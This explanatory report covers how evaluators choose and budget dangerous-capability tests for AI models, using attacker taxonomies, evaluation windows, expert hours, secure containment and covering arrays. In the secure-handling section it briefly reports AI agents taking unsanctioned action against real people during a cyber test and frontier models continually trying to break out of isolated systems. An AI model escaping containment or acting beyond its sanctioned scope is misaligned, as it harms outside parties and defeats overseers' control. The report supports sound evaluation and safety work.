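# Choosing which dangerous-capability tests to run when there are many kinds of attacker and little time

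## What the tests measure and why attacker profiles multiply them

Before releasing a new AI model, a developer usually runs dangerous-capability tests, which check whether the model can do, or help someone do, something that could cause severe harm. Most of these tests concern cyberattacks and biological, chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons. The results help the developer decide whether to release the model, to whom, and with what safeguards. The calendar time between evaluators getting the model and that decision is called the evaluation window. More tests are worth running than fit into the window, so someone has to choose. Each test they drop leaves some attacker or method of attack unchecked.

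Test results can affect whether a developer continues training. In August 2026, OpenAI was testing Astra, an unreleased model. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that, after expert assessments and a few days of internal evaluations, the company could not rule out critical cyber capabilities. According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*, the company paused two weeks of training aimed at deployment and kept its largest planned training run on hold.

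OpenAI lacked a rule-out strong enough to support a release decision. A rule-out is a conclusion that a model lacks a dangerous capability, and it requires a lot of testing. One successful attack is enough to show that a capability exists, but to show that it is absent, evaluators have to cover every kind of attacker who might plausibly succeed. David Krueger, a professor of machine learning at the research institute Mila, went further before the Canadian House of Commons in February 2026, saying that the available tests can show that a system is dangerous but "cannot show that it is safe" (quoted in Zhang 2026, *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*).

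### Uplift and elicitation

*Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a guide from the Washington think tank CSIS, calls a capability dangerous when it materially weakens a constraint on a credible path to harm, so an impressive skill may not qualify. The guide pictures an attacker climbing a ladder whose rungs are resources such as money, expertise, materials or a laboratory. The attacker already has some rungs, and a model can add others. Whether the attacker reaches the top depends on which rungs are still missing, so the same model poses different risks when used by a novice, a trained expert, a well-equipped organization or a state.

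Evaluators use "uplift" to mean how much better an actor does with the model than with the other means available. Both results depend on the actor. A virologist may gain little from an explanation that a newcomer needs, while the newcomer may gain a lot from it and still fail in the laboratory.

Organizations use the word "uplift" differently. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) compares four of them. The research organization RAND counts any increase in human performance from access to AI, while the UK's AI Safety Institute focuses on harmful tasks by bad actors. Anthropic has a similar focus but gives no methodological definition. OpenAI rarely uses the term, and has used it to mean the change from one model version to the next. The baseline also varies. OpenAI's threshold for biological and chemical weapons compares the model with "unlimited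 access to baseline of tools available in 2021", as quoted in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*. A trial run today would more naturally compare it with today's internet.

Elicitation is the effort to draw out a model's full ability through prompting, tools or further training. Too little of it makes a model look safer than it is. Zhang cites the UK institute's work on cyber tasks, where success rates rose as evaluators let the model generate more text. This suggests that earlier tests with tighter limits on text had underestimated what attackers could get out of the model.

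How much elicitation is enough depends on the attacker. A group with a copy of the model and a cluster of processors can retrain it, which someone typing into a chat window cannot do. A scoring rule can credit the model with a task if it succeeds once in five attempts or once in a hundred, and Zhang points out that the right number also depends on how much time and money the attacker can keep spending.

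### Three kinds of test, and who the attacker is in each

Automated tests put questions or multi-step tasks to the model with no human participant. LAB-Bench, for example, has more than 2,400 multiple-choice questions on skills such as interpreting figures and manipulating DNA sequences, and the Virology Capabilities Test has 322 questions about practical virology lab problems. Such tests are easy to repeat and cover many topics. But treating their scores as a measure of risk assumes that an attacker would get exactly as much out of the model as the test harness does.

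That assumption can fail in both directions. A real attacker can spend hours asking follow-up questions, which a one-question test misses. A real attacker can also use the model badly. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, found that models working alone often outscored novices working with models. (The first author there is Chen Bo Calvin Zhang; the taxonomy of attackers is by James Zhang.)

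In expert red-teaming, specialists play the adversary and probe the model for weaknesses or for help with a harmful plan, so the test represents an attacker with roughly the same knowledge. Results depend heavily on which experts take part and what resources they have. If a microbiologist finds that a model speeds up their work, evaluators still don't know what a beginner could do with it.

Uplift trials come closest to measuring uplift directly, because they compare people who have the model with similar people who don't. Zhang and colleagues recruited 57 biology novices. Ten had no science background and alternated between using models and using only the internet. The other 47 had scientific or technical training and some programming experience, and typically did one task in one condition. Across eight sets of biology tasks, some lasting up to 13 hours, novices with models were 4.16 times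 as accurate as those without (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). Novices with models also beat experts who had only the internet on three of the four task sets that had expert scores.

All of that work was done on a computer. CSIS reports two other findings together. In one study, non-experts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people using the internet alone. In a laboratory trial with 153 participants, access to models from mid-2025 made no significant difference to whether people completed a multi-stage procedure. Those models are now well behind the frontier, so the laboratory result is weak reassurance about current ones. But the two findings together show that evaluators can get a different result by changing the task while keeping the attacker roughly the same.

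Changing the attacker is harder, because a trial's result applies only to the people who took part. *Principles and Guidelines* advises treating a single study as evidence about one combination of people, task, setting and model. Nobody can recruit real attackers, and *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) says a representative group is "probably impossible" to assemble. It says most such studies will probably use college students, who tend to be motivated and already familiar with AI systems.

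Even students are hard to recruit in large numbers. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) reports that researchers invited over 7,000 people, registered more than 2,000 and vetted each registrant by hand. They ended up with 527 usable red teams, spread over four weapons domains and three experimental conditions. Every participant represented a non-expert. To study trained microbiologists, the researchers would have to recruit again from a much smaller pool.

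### How developers describe the attacker

A developer's safety policy should specify which attackers matter, since it sets the thresholds that the tests inform. Zhang collected every description of an attacker from twelve developers' policies as they stood on April 21, 2026. The most detailed, from the coding company Magic, is of a malicious actor at the level of a talented computer science undergraduate, who spends three months and $1 million on computing to break critical infrastructure. An evaluator could build a test from that description. Amazon describes the attacker for weapons of mass destruction as "a non-subject matter expert". Google DeepMind refers to "low to medium resourced actors" and Meta to "a group with extensive resources", but neither gives a figure for those resources. Cohere, NAVER and Nvidia describe no attacker at all.

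The policies that define their labels define them differently. OpenAI's "novice" is "anyone with a basic relevant technical background". Anthropic gives an undergraduate degree in science or engineering as its example of a basic technical background. Microsoft gives an education in those subjects as its example of a medium-skilled actor. So a recent chemistry graduate is a novice under one policy and medium-skilled under another, and two developers could test the same graduate and assign the results different levels of concern.

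The descriptions also change between versions. In March 2025 Anthropic added a threshold for uplift to "moderately resourced state programs", according to the version history of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*. Version 3.1, which the survey covers, refers to moderately resourced teams with expert backing. The survey is already partly out of date, because version 3.4 of the policy (2026) took effect on July 8 and OpenAI was rewriting its own framework in August.

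The other half of a threshold, the amount of risk a developer will accept, is no better defined. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve policies against 65 criteria drawn partly from aviation and nuclear power. Every developer scored below 25% on defining its risk tolerance, often because the thresholds used words such as "severe" without defining them measurably.

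A test result can be inconclusive without detailed threat modeling, which means working out who would attempt the harm and how. Shanghai AI Laboratory's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) tested 18 models and could not rule out that most of them had crossed its early-warning line for biological and chemical risk. The laboratory wrote that any stronger claim would need such modeling.

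### One scale or six attributes

The best-known attempt to standardize attacker profiles is the operational capacity scale, OC1 to OC5, which RAND published in 2024 in a report on protecting model weights (a trained model's learned parameters). *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reprints the definitions. Each level describes an operation, with upper limits on its people, time and money.

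| Level | People | Time | Budget | What they start with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1, amateur attempts | One person with limited professional expertise in information security | Several days | $1,000 | No infrastructure and no access to the target |
| OC2, professional opportunistic efforts | One broadly capable professional | Several weeks | $10,000 | Personal cyber infrastructure |
| OC3, cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, or an insider | Several months | $1 million | Major attack infrastructure; an insider has access to the target instead |
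| OC4, standard operations by leading institutions | 100 people from several professions | A year | $10 million | Vast infrastructure and state resources |
| OC5, top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of the public state of the art | Years | $1 billion | State infrastructure and access built up over decades |

RAND acknowledges that attackers differ in funding, expertise, workforce, access and infrastructure, and that it simplified these differences into one scale on which each level includes everything below it. This works well enough for deciding how much protection a building or server needs. OC3 fits the scale worst because it includes both a ten-person criminal group and a single disgruntled employee. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues explain that the two are grouped because robust defense against either takes a comparable investment.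 An evaluator has a different problem, since the employee and the criminal group would want different things from a model.

Zhang's taxonomy, written as a master's project at Tsinghua University, describes an attacker by six separate attributes, each divided into tiers. An actor profile takes one tier from each row of the table. The last column draws on Zhang's suggestions for how each attribute should shape a test.

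| Attribute | Tiers, from lowest to highest | What it changes in a test |
|---|---|---|
| Technical sophistication | S1 prompts existing interfaces; S2 runs its own copy of a model; S3 builds tools and workflows around models; S4 alters model weights; S5 goes beyond known methods | How far elicitation goes, from prompts to retraining |
| Prior domain knowledge | P1 none; P2 knows concepts and follows protocols; P3 has some specific expertise and can plan; P4 carries out and troubleshoots work alone; P5 has mastery and innovates | Who takes part, and which steps evaluators supply in advance |
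| Organizational capacity | C1 one person or a cluster of up to four; C2 an informal group of about four to twelve; C3 twelve to thirty people with defined roles; C4 thirty to a hundred under central command; C5 a lasting institution of a hundred or more | One person in one session, or a team over many |
| Operational infrastructure | I1 public resources; I2 access to restricted resources through an institution or insider role; I3 purpose-built facilities of its own; I4 large-scale, sustained facilities | The software and equipment in the test environment |
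| Financial capacity | F1 under $1,000; F2 $1,000 to $50,000; F3 $50,000 to $1 million; F4 $1 million to $10 million; F5 over $10 million | How much evaluators spend on the attempt |
| Time horizon | T1 under a day; T2 a day to a week; T3 a week to a month; T4 one to six months; T5 over six months | Length of the task, including time to get used to the tools |

Two pairs of attacker attributes are easy to confuse. Technical sophistication means skill with AI systems, while domain knowledge means skill in the harmful field, so a chemist may have plenty of domain knowledge and no technical sophistication. Infrastructure covers what an attacker already has, and what they could buy falls under financial capacity.

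The evidence behind the tiers is uneven. Zhang bases the money tiers mainly on a study of forty terrorist plots in Western Europe between 1994 and 2013, nearly all of which cost less than $50,000. The September 11 attacks, at roughly $900,000 in 2026 dollars, fall in F3, and the sarin program of the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, at about $69 million, falls in F5. Data on operations that large are sparse, and Zhang calls the top tier preliminary. The time tiers rest on one source for how long American terrorists spent preparing and another for how long hackers stayed inside a network before anyone noticed. Zhang uses both only as rough proxies, so an evaluator should not read much into whether an attacker sits just above or just below a boundary.

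The six attributes have 29 tiers in total, and because the attributes vary independently, the number of possible attacker profiles is the product of their tier counts. Five attributes have five tiers each and one has four, which gives 5⁵ × 4 = 12,500 profiles before anyone specifies a harm or a task. Pairing each profile with biological, chemical, radiological, nuclear and cyber harm would make 62,500 combinations, each of which evaluators could examine with an automated test, a red team or an uplift trial.

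Nobody needs to run all of these. Some profiles are nearly impossible, such as a lone person with under $1,000 who operates high-containment laboratories, and many others are similar enough to share a test. Narrowing the list to a testable set is a separate task, and it is hard because a difference of one tier can matter a great deal or hardly at all.

### Two "moderately capable" attackers

Zhang works through two profiles. One is a radicalized graduate researcher in microbiology who works alone, has access to a shared university laboratory and less than $1,000, and has been pursuing the plan for several months (S2, P3, C1, I2, F1, T4). The other is an informally led criminal group of five that wants quick money and has commercial hacking tools and rented infrastructure (S3, P2, C2, I3, F3, T2). The tier numbers add up to 13 for the researcher and 15 for the group, out of a possible 29,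 so either could fairly be described as moderately capable.

The researcher and the criminal group need different things from a model. The researcher already knows the biology, so a model that recites it adds little. The open question is whether it can help someone short of money and colleagues plan and organize months of work. Zhang suggests tests built around multi-step planning, with participants at doctoral or postdoctoral level rather than second-year undergraduates. The criminal group has money and some skill with AI but knows little about its targets. For this group, Zhang suggests testing whether the model speeds up research on a target and lowers the expertise an attack requires, using knowledge-retrieval tests and several continuous sessions to simulate a team working under time pressure. A reassuring result on the researcher's test would provide almost no evidence about the risk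 from the group.

On RAND's scale, the group has an OC3 budget, about an OC1 amount of time, and a headcount between OC2 and OC3. The researcher has an OC1 budget and OC3 patience. The scale was written for operations against an organization's security, so it has no natural place for the researcher's access to a university laboratory, which may matter more than budget or patience. An evaluator who had to pick one level for each attacker would lose the facts that decide which test to run.

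Filling in a profile also takes judgment, and Zhang's own examples are inconsistent. The researcher is coded S2, meaning someone who runs and controls their own copy of a model, but is described as having minimal experience beyond basic consumer interfaces, which is S1. The group is coded I3, meaning it controls its own infrastructure, but that infrastructure is described as rented. Slips like these change what evaluators test. For an S1 attacker, they would try prompts against the product as released, safeguards included, while for S2 they would have to consider a copy running on the attacker's own machine, where the developer's filters and monitoring do not apply.

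Zhang suggests the matched tests tentatively and ran no experiment to see whether they predict misuse better than generic ones. The case for them rests on argument and on evaluators' repeated experience that participants' expertise and resources change the results. That is probably enough to justify Zhang's main recommendation, which is to write down the attacker profile before designing the test.

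The taxonomy describes actors but does not rank tests. It contains no estimates of how many people fit a profile, how likely they are to try, how much harm they would do, or what resources testing for them would require. An evaluator with completed profiles still needs a rule for allocating the evaluation time, such as prioritizing by expected harm, starting with the steps that now stop attackers, or starting with the most capable attacker on the list.

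## Stating the budget: calendar time, expert hours and secure handling

Before choosing a rule for allocating evaluation time, an evaluator has to write down how much there is to allocate. The budget works better as three limits than as a single sum of money: working days in the evaluation window, hours from qualified experts, and days in a secure setting for restricted tests, whose questions, answers or tools are hazardous enough to need vetted staff. An eight-week uplift trial cannot fit into a four-week window at any price, and a large grant will not produce an available virologist or a secure computing environment within a few days.

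Expert hours add up across tests, so ten tests at 20 hours each need 200 hours. Secure days also add up if the environment can host only one test at a time. Calendar days don't, because tests can run in parallel, but the longest chain of steps that must follow one another, such as setting up, running sessions, grading and writing up, has to fit into the window. If the window has T days, the experts have H hours and the secure environment is free for R days, a plan is feasible only if its longest chain takes at most T days, its expert hours total at most H and its secure days total at most R.

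Money can raise all three limits, but mostly before the model arrives. That makes preparation part of the budget too.

### Calendar time

Evaluators now get much less time to test models. OpenAI allowed six months for testing GPT-4 in 2023. By April 2025 it was giving evaluators days, sometimes less than a week, according to Financial Times reporting relayed in City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*. OpenAI replied that it still prioritized safety, through automated tools and tests on nearly final models.

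More recent access periods are about as short. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that outside evaluators had one week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and one week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models' biology capabilities, had access to two pre-release versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 from April 2 to 9, 2026. For Astra, OpenAI agreed to five business days. SecureBio reduced the scope of its assessment and then got only four days, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies AI capabilities, told NPR that outside evaluators often get 10 to 14 days' notice before a public release.

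These windows are well short of the published standards. Charnock and colleagues report that the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most model evaluations. AEF-1, a standard that several evaluation organizations have voluntarily adopted, also says that at least 20 are often necessary. Neither standard guarantees evaluators that much time. The code's commitments apply only to companies that sign it, and NPR notes that EU law recommends outside evaluators but doesn't require them.

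In the United States, a voluntary framework from June 2026 provides for government access up to 30 days before release. Thirty calendar days contain 20 to 22 weekdays, which is close to the European figure. But this time is for the government's own assessment of cybersecurity risks, and the White House does not plan to publish the details, according to Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security*. An outside evaluator cannot count on getting any of those days.

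An older benchmark for the budget is the example protocol that METR, a nonprofit evaluator, published in 2024. METR wanted a small team to be able to complete it in around a month for a few million dollars. The protocol covered only the risk from models that carry out harmful tasks on their own, and explicitly left out models that help people make weapons. So even as a design goal, that budget covered only one part of the list of tests now derived from attacker profiles.

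The length of the window also determines which tests are possible. Charnock and colleagues write that in one to three weeks, evaluators can use existing prompts and public benchmarks and find obvious vulnerabilities. They usually have no time to design new tests, adapt old ones or re-run those that failed. Longer windows allow all of this, and enough repetition for reliable statistics.

Repeating tasks matters most when evaluators want to rule out a dangerous capability. If a safety argument needs 95% confidence that a model is below some threshold, METR's protocol requires evaluators to keep repeating the tasks until the whole confidence interval is below it, with a correction for stopping early. If they can't, for example because they run out of days, they have to treat the model as above the threshold, because the data don't support a claim that it is below.

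The value of testing time also depends on which version of the model the evaluators have. The version of GPT-5.5 that SecureBio tested refused most of the work on a protein-design test, and the few remaining runs did not provide enough evidence to support conclusions. For the next assessment, SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* describes access to a "railfree" variant, which had its filters switched off and did not show the refusals that models learn in training. On a task about evading the screening of DNA orders, the safeguarded version refused outright, while the railfree one set a new high score. A week with the safeguarded version would have revealed very little about that capability. The budget should therefore state which version the evaluators will have and for how long.

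A longer evaluation requires the developer to supervise outsiders for longer and may delay a release. The model may also change so much in 20 business days that the evaluators' results no longer describe the released version. Embedding evaluators in the company might ease both problems, since they could start before a release candidate exists and follow the model as it changes. In mid-September 2026, Anthropic announced the first such arrangement, with the consulting firm Accenture, whose evaluators were to have employee-like access. Accenture also has a business relationship with Anthropic to promote Anthropic's AI tools to companies, which NPR raises as a potential conflict of interest.

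The plan should state the number of working days between getting usable access and the date the decision-makers need an answer, minus the time for setup and write-up. SecureBio's experience with Astra suggests planning for a day or two less than the developer promises.

### Expert hours

Experts write the questions, play the attacker, set the human baseline and grade the results. Published figures for this work are incomplete but give a sense of its scale.

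Open-ended red-teaming can take few expert hours. Three SecureBio scientists with doctorates and a combined 36 years of laboratory experience spent about 22 hours in total talking to GPT-5.5. In that time they were able to judge its reasoning and found that benign framing could weaken some refusals. They did not have enough time for a systematic attempt to break the safeguards, and SecureBio said it was uncertain whether the safeguards would hold against a highly motivated user.

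Published figures for how many hours cyber tests take are scarcer. The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* reports that a team at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI, formerly the AI Safety Institute) took about six hours to get hacking tips out of OpenAI's newest chatbot. This figure is easy to misuse in a budget because it is the time to a first success. If several people worked throughout, the expert hours were a multiple of six, and a team that finds nothing in six hours has no equally natural point to stop.

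Human baselines take longer, but evaluators can reuse them. For *ABC-Bench*, Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues (2026) collected 175 hours of work from biologists on three computer-based tasks, with a limit of five hours per task and a payment of $200 for each one finished. That comes to roughly $7,000, or $40 an hour, which is trivial next to the cost of a frontier model. Finding the biologists was harder, because each needed a relevant doctorate or equivalent industry experience, at least a year of molecular biology or cloning work and at least two years of Python programming. The researchers checked résumés and used screenshots to check that nobody used AI. They then compared eight models with the same baseline, using software to grade the answers.

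Longer tasks are harder to fit into the testing period. The top level of METR's 2024 task suite contained work that would take a person 64 to 256 hours, such as finding a weakness in a network and writing a worm to exploit it. At 40 hours a week, one attempt would take a skilled person from about a week and a half to more than six weeks. Hiring more people would produce more attempts, but no attempt would finish sooner, so human baselines for tasks this long have to be completed before testing starts.

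Uplift trials also need many hours from participants, which the budget should list separately. Novices' time is inexpensive, but recruiting and vetting them can use up the time available for testing before anyone starts a task. Researchers did this by hand for the study with 527 red teams.

Experts then have to grade what the participants produce. Suppose 60 participants each write one plan, and two experts each spend half an hour on every plan. Grading takes 60 expert hours, nearly three times what SecureBio's scientists spent with GPT-5.5, unless automatic scoring can do part of it. Automated tests use expert time too. METR recommends that someone read the transcript of every run that gets less than full marks, to check whether a software bug or an ambiguous task lowered the score. At 15 minutes each, reading 120 such transcripts takes 30 hours.

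Expert hours in one field cannot replace hours in another. A penetration tester cannot grade a virology protocol, and few virologists could grade every virology question. One of SecureBio's benchmarks covers knowledge that only a handful of specialists in the world have. An evaluator should therefore set a separate limit on expert hours for each field and, where the expertise is rare, list the specialists by name.

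Computing is easier to buy at short notice. METR suggests budgeting at least twice as much for the model's computing as it would cost to pay a person to do the same task. For a 128-hour task at $100 an hour, that means at least $25,600. Evaluators can often fix a shortage of computing with money, which is a good reason to list its cost separately from the other three limits.

Large institutions have an advantage because they can do much of the work in advance. AISI says building its test suites took thousands of hours. The institute has about 100 employees and £360 million in government backing, while its US counterpart was due to receive about $10 million in 2026, according to The New York Times. Two evaluators with the same 20-day window can therefore complete very different amounts of testing.

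### Secure handling

A restricted test needs people whom both the developer and the evaluator trust, a system that keeps the model contained, and rules about who may see the results. Any of these can delay a test even when there are enough days and expert hours.

For vetting, Charnock and colleagues list personnel screening, confidentiality agreements, temporary accounts that switch off automatically, on-site document rooms and logs of what each person opened. They say that full access to a model's internals poses the greatest security risks and could help someone reconstruct the model. They add that, in extreme cases, a malicious evaluator could use a version without refusals to help with a cyberattack. The developer has to staff these controls and may not have enough people with the right experience.

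Isolation limits what the model itself can reach. In October 2026 three US agencies published voluntary guidance on training and testing highly capable AI agents. According to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, operators should give an agent only the access its task requires, restrict its network connections to an approved list and route them through a monitored gateway. Senior leaders should be satisfied with the level of risk before an evaluation starts or resumes.

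Such an environment takes time to build. In August 2026 OpenAI was moving work on Astra to more secure systems, and a significant number of training and evaluation workloads had to wait until their environments were ready, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). The company estimated its expanded monitoring added 20% to the computing cost of the model activity it covered. By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described research systems cut off entirely from the internet that the company's strongest models were continually trying to break out of.

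An evaluator can also lose the secure capacity to run some tests without warning. AISI's *Incident Report* disclosed that in July 2026, AI agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organizations during a routine cyber test. The institute paused its highest-risk cyber tests until it had tightened controls on internet access, set up real-time monitoring, and reassessed how it designs tests and their environments. It had made these changes by October 1, when AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) announced that most evaluation activity could resume. The institute could not have run the paused tests in a 20-day window that opened in August, however many experts were available.

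The new controls may also change what a test measures. AISI had given the agents internet access because a real attacker would have it. With less access, a failed attack is weaker evidence that an attacker with an ordinary connection would fail too. There are good reasons to restrict access anyway, but an evaluator who does so should record this limitation next to the result.

#### When the test material is the hazard

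A dangerous-capability test can add to the risk it measures. A good set of questions shows which steps matter, an answer key explains how to do them, and transcripts of successful runs may contain usable help. For example, the railfree GPT-5.6 Sol reliably identified a known method of evading one commercial DNA screening system. SecureBio judged the method inconvenient in practice, but someone still had to store the transcripts.

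The budget for a restricted test should include the expected harm from a leak, which is the probability of a leak multiplied by the harm it would do. Nobody can estimate either number well, but the probability grows with the number of people who have access. If each person with the answer key has an independent 1% chance of leaking it, the chance of at least one leak is about 5% with five people (1 − 0.99⁵) and about 18% with twenty. The 1% is invented, but the calculation is a reason to give the answer key only to the graders.

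A leak also damages the test, because a later model trained on the answers can score well without having the skill. SecureBio keeps some tasks entirely private and compares scores on them with scores on tasks it has shared, since a gap may mean the shared ones have leaked. It also adds canary strings, distinctive bits of text that make stray copies easy to find. When it runs private tests for developers, it withholds the solutions and reports only summary scores so they cannot tune a model to particular questions.

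A less hazardous test is sometimes enough. SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test excludes overtly hazardous material, while a companion test asks about specific high-concern pathogens. The companion test measures dangerous capabilities more directly, but leaking it would probably do more harm. If the Virology Capabilities Test alone would lead to the same release decision, running the companion test adds leak risk for little benefit.

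When one evaluator cannot publish its results, others may spend their own days and expert hours repeating the same test. SecureBio withholds hazardous details, says whether the redactions materially affect its conclusions, and does not let developers remove unfavorable findings. Government evaluators may have less freedom. In June 2026, Trump administration officials told the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the main US government body for testing models, to stop publishing its assessments while they implemented a new executive order, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*.

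### A budget entry for one test

An evaluator can write an entry like this for each candidate test. This example covers a set of expert conversations about virology, roughly the size of SecureBio's work on GPT-5.5. Its numbers are illustrative, except for the 22 hours of conversation.

| Item | What to record | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Days in the window | Working days from usable access to a usable result | 5 days: one for setup, three for conversations, one for write-up |
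| Expert hours | Hours by field, including grading and reading transcripts | 34 hours from virologists: 22 in conversation and 12 reviewing transcripts |
| Restricted or not | The reason, the secure days needed and who may see what | Restricted, 4 secure days; only the three virologists and one security officer see transcripts |
| Preparation before the model arrives | Everything that does not depend on the new model | Vet and hire the virologists, fix the attacker profile, write the questions, rehearse on an older model, agree on redaction rules |
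| Decision it informs | The choice, and the result that would change it | Whether to release with the current biology safeguards; if the model gives usable help with a step named in advance, the developer strengthens them first |

The last row is the most important to fill in early. If the evaluator and the developer cannot name a result that would change the decision, they should first run the tests for which they can.

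Suppose the window has 20 working days, the virologists can offer 100 hours and the secure environment is free for 10 days. Two tests of this size use 68 hours and 8 secure days. A third would bring the totals to 102 hours and 12 secure days, exceeding both limits even though the calendar still has room. Finding another virologist during the window would fix only the shortage of hours, and only if that person had already been vetted.

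## Reducing thousands of attacker profiles to a set that can be tested

Zhang's six attributes allow 12,500 actor profiles, but an evaluator with 20 working days and 100 hours of virologists' time can run only two sets of expert conversations. The evaluator therefore removes profiles that could not exist, merges those that would lead to the same test, and chooses representatives from the rest.

Naming the decision first helps narrow the set of profiles. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (Gekker, Segal and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an official deciding whether to allow the deployment of a system that might help software developers attack critical infrastructure. The official cares only about the coming year and one jurisdiction, so if that jurisdiction has no nuclear plants, the tests don't need a nuclear scenario. The official then narrows the concern to insiders. Because insiders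 already know their employer's network, help with researching the target from outside matters little, and the test can concentrate on moving between machines inside the network. In Zhang's terms, an insider has infrastructure tier I2, and fixing that attribute leaves 3,125 profiles.

### Removing impossible profiles

Because any tier can be combined with any other, some profiles make no sense. An attacker with less than $1,000 (F1) does not run large-scale, sustained facilities (I4), and an institution of a hundred or more people (C5) has more than $1,000 to spend. Excluding both combinations removes 1,000 profiles, or 8% of the total.

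An evaluator should be wary of excluding more profiles, because an unusual one may still be real. Zhang gives the example of a small extremist cell with little money or infrastructure but plenty of domain knowledge and time. Misapplying the definitions can also exclude a real profile. A badly paid technician with a key to a high-containment laboratory may look like F1 with I4. But the employer controls the laboratory and can take the key back, so the technician is I2 and should stay on the list. An evaluator should write each exclusion as a rule with a reason, so that a colleague can challenge it.

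### Turning tiers into test settings

Merging removes far more profiles than pruning. Software testers call it equivalence partitioning. *Practical Combinatorial Testing* (Kuhn, Kacker and Lei, 2010), a guide from the US standards agency NIST, explains the method. In one example, a program admits ordinary employees between 9 am and 5 pm. The program records the time in minutes, but its behavior changes only at those two times. A tester can therefore divide the day into three ranges and test a few clock times from each, especially near the boundaries.

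Two tiers belong together if the evaluator would run the same test for both. To check this, the evaluator has to translate each attribute into a test setting. The table shows one possible translation for a model hosted on the developer's own servers, with a 20-day evaluation window.

| Attribute | Test setting | Settings, with the tiers each one represents |
|---|---|---|
| Technical sophistication | Elicitation | Prompts through the ordinary interface (S1–S2); tools and workflows built around the model (S3–S5) |
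| Prior domain knowledge | Hints or participants | No hints, or novices (P1–P2); some steps supplied, or people with graduate training (P3); most steps supplied, or specialists (P4–P5) |
| Organizational capacity | Roles and sessions | One person (C1); a team over several sessions, with roles where the profile has them (C2–C5) |
| Operational infrastructure | Tools | Public software (I1); what a university or company would have (I2); a purpose-built environment (I3–I4) |
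| Financial capacity | Computing | Up to $1,000 (F1); up to $50,000 (F2); up to $1 million (F3–F5) |
| Time horizon | Duration | One day (T1); one week (T2); two weeks (T3–T5) |

Hints let an automated test represent an attacker who already knows how to do part of the work. Zhang suggests preparing subtasks that match this knowledge. Otherwise the model may fail at a step the attacker wouldn't have needed help with, and the evaluator would underestimate how much the model helps with the rest.

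Even the poorest attacker can afford enough computing for a very long attempt. Zhang quotes an April 2026 price of $3 per million output tokens (word fragments) for the open model Kimi K2.5, so $1,000 buys about 333 million tokens. Tests also need extra time for orientation, because a one-day test that includes half a day of orientation represents an attacker with only half a day.

These settings leave 2 × 3 × 2 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 324 combinations instead of 12,500. Some mergers are fairly safe. For example, someone who knows how to run their own copy of a model (S2) gains little from that skill when the developer keeps the weights private. Other mergers only reflect the evaluator's limits. The top three money tiers share a setting because few evaluators will spend more than $1 million on one test, and the top three time tiers share one because the time for testing runs out. A group with $10 million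 and a year is very different from one with $100,000 and three weeks, and the test will probably understate what the better-funded group could do.

Pruning has to come before merging. Once I3 and I4 are merged into one setting, the evaluator can no longer exclude I4 alone, and may build a test environment for a penniless attacker with industrial facilities. If the rule excluding that combination is already written down, the evaluator knows to build the environment for I3 instead.

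### Choosing profiles that cover every pair

Even 324 tests are too many, so the evaluator needs a sample. Kuhn and colleagues recommend a covering array, a list of tests in which every combination of values from any two parameters appears at least once. Stronger arrays do the same for any three or four parameters. In one of their examples, an application has to run on 72 combinations of operating system, browser, network protocol, processor and database, and ten tests cover every pair of values. In another, a panel of 34 on-off switches has about 17 billion settings, and 33 tests cover every combination of settings for any three switches.

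A small set of tests is enough because each test covers many combinations of tiers. An actor profile has six tiers, one for each attribute, which form 15 pairs and 20 triples. Zhang's full taxonomy contains 350 pairs of tiers from different attributes, and 25 profiles can cover them all. 125 profiles are enough to cover the 2,250 triples.

Covering every pair of tiers takes at least 25 profiles. Money and time have five tiers each, which makes 5 × 5 = 25 combinations, and each profile includes only one of them because it has one budget and one time horizon. By the same argument, covering every triple takes at least 5 × 5 × 5 = 125 profiles. *Combinatorial Aspects of Covering Arrays* (Colbourn, 2004) gives the general rule that the minimum is at least the product of the two largest tier counts for pairs, or the three largest for triples. Infrastructure has only four tiers, but that doesn't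 lower the minimum, because the other five attributes have five each.

It is harder to show that 25 profiles are enough. Bush (1952) did this in *Orthogonal Arrays of Index Unity*, using polynomials over finite number systems. For pairs, the method is short enough to do by hand. We number the tiers from 0 to 4 instead of 1 to 5. We then choose two numbers, *a* and *b*, each from 0 to 4, and calculate the profile as follows, subtracting 5 whenever a result is above 4.

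| Attribute | Value |
|---|---|
| Technical sophistication | *a* |
| Prior domain knowledge | *a* + *b* |
| Organizational capacity | *a* + 2*b* |
| Financial capacity | *a* + 3*b* |
| Time horizon | *a* + 4*b* |
| Operational infrastructure | *b* |

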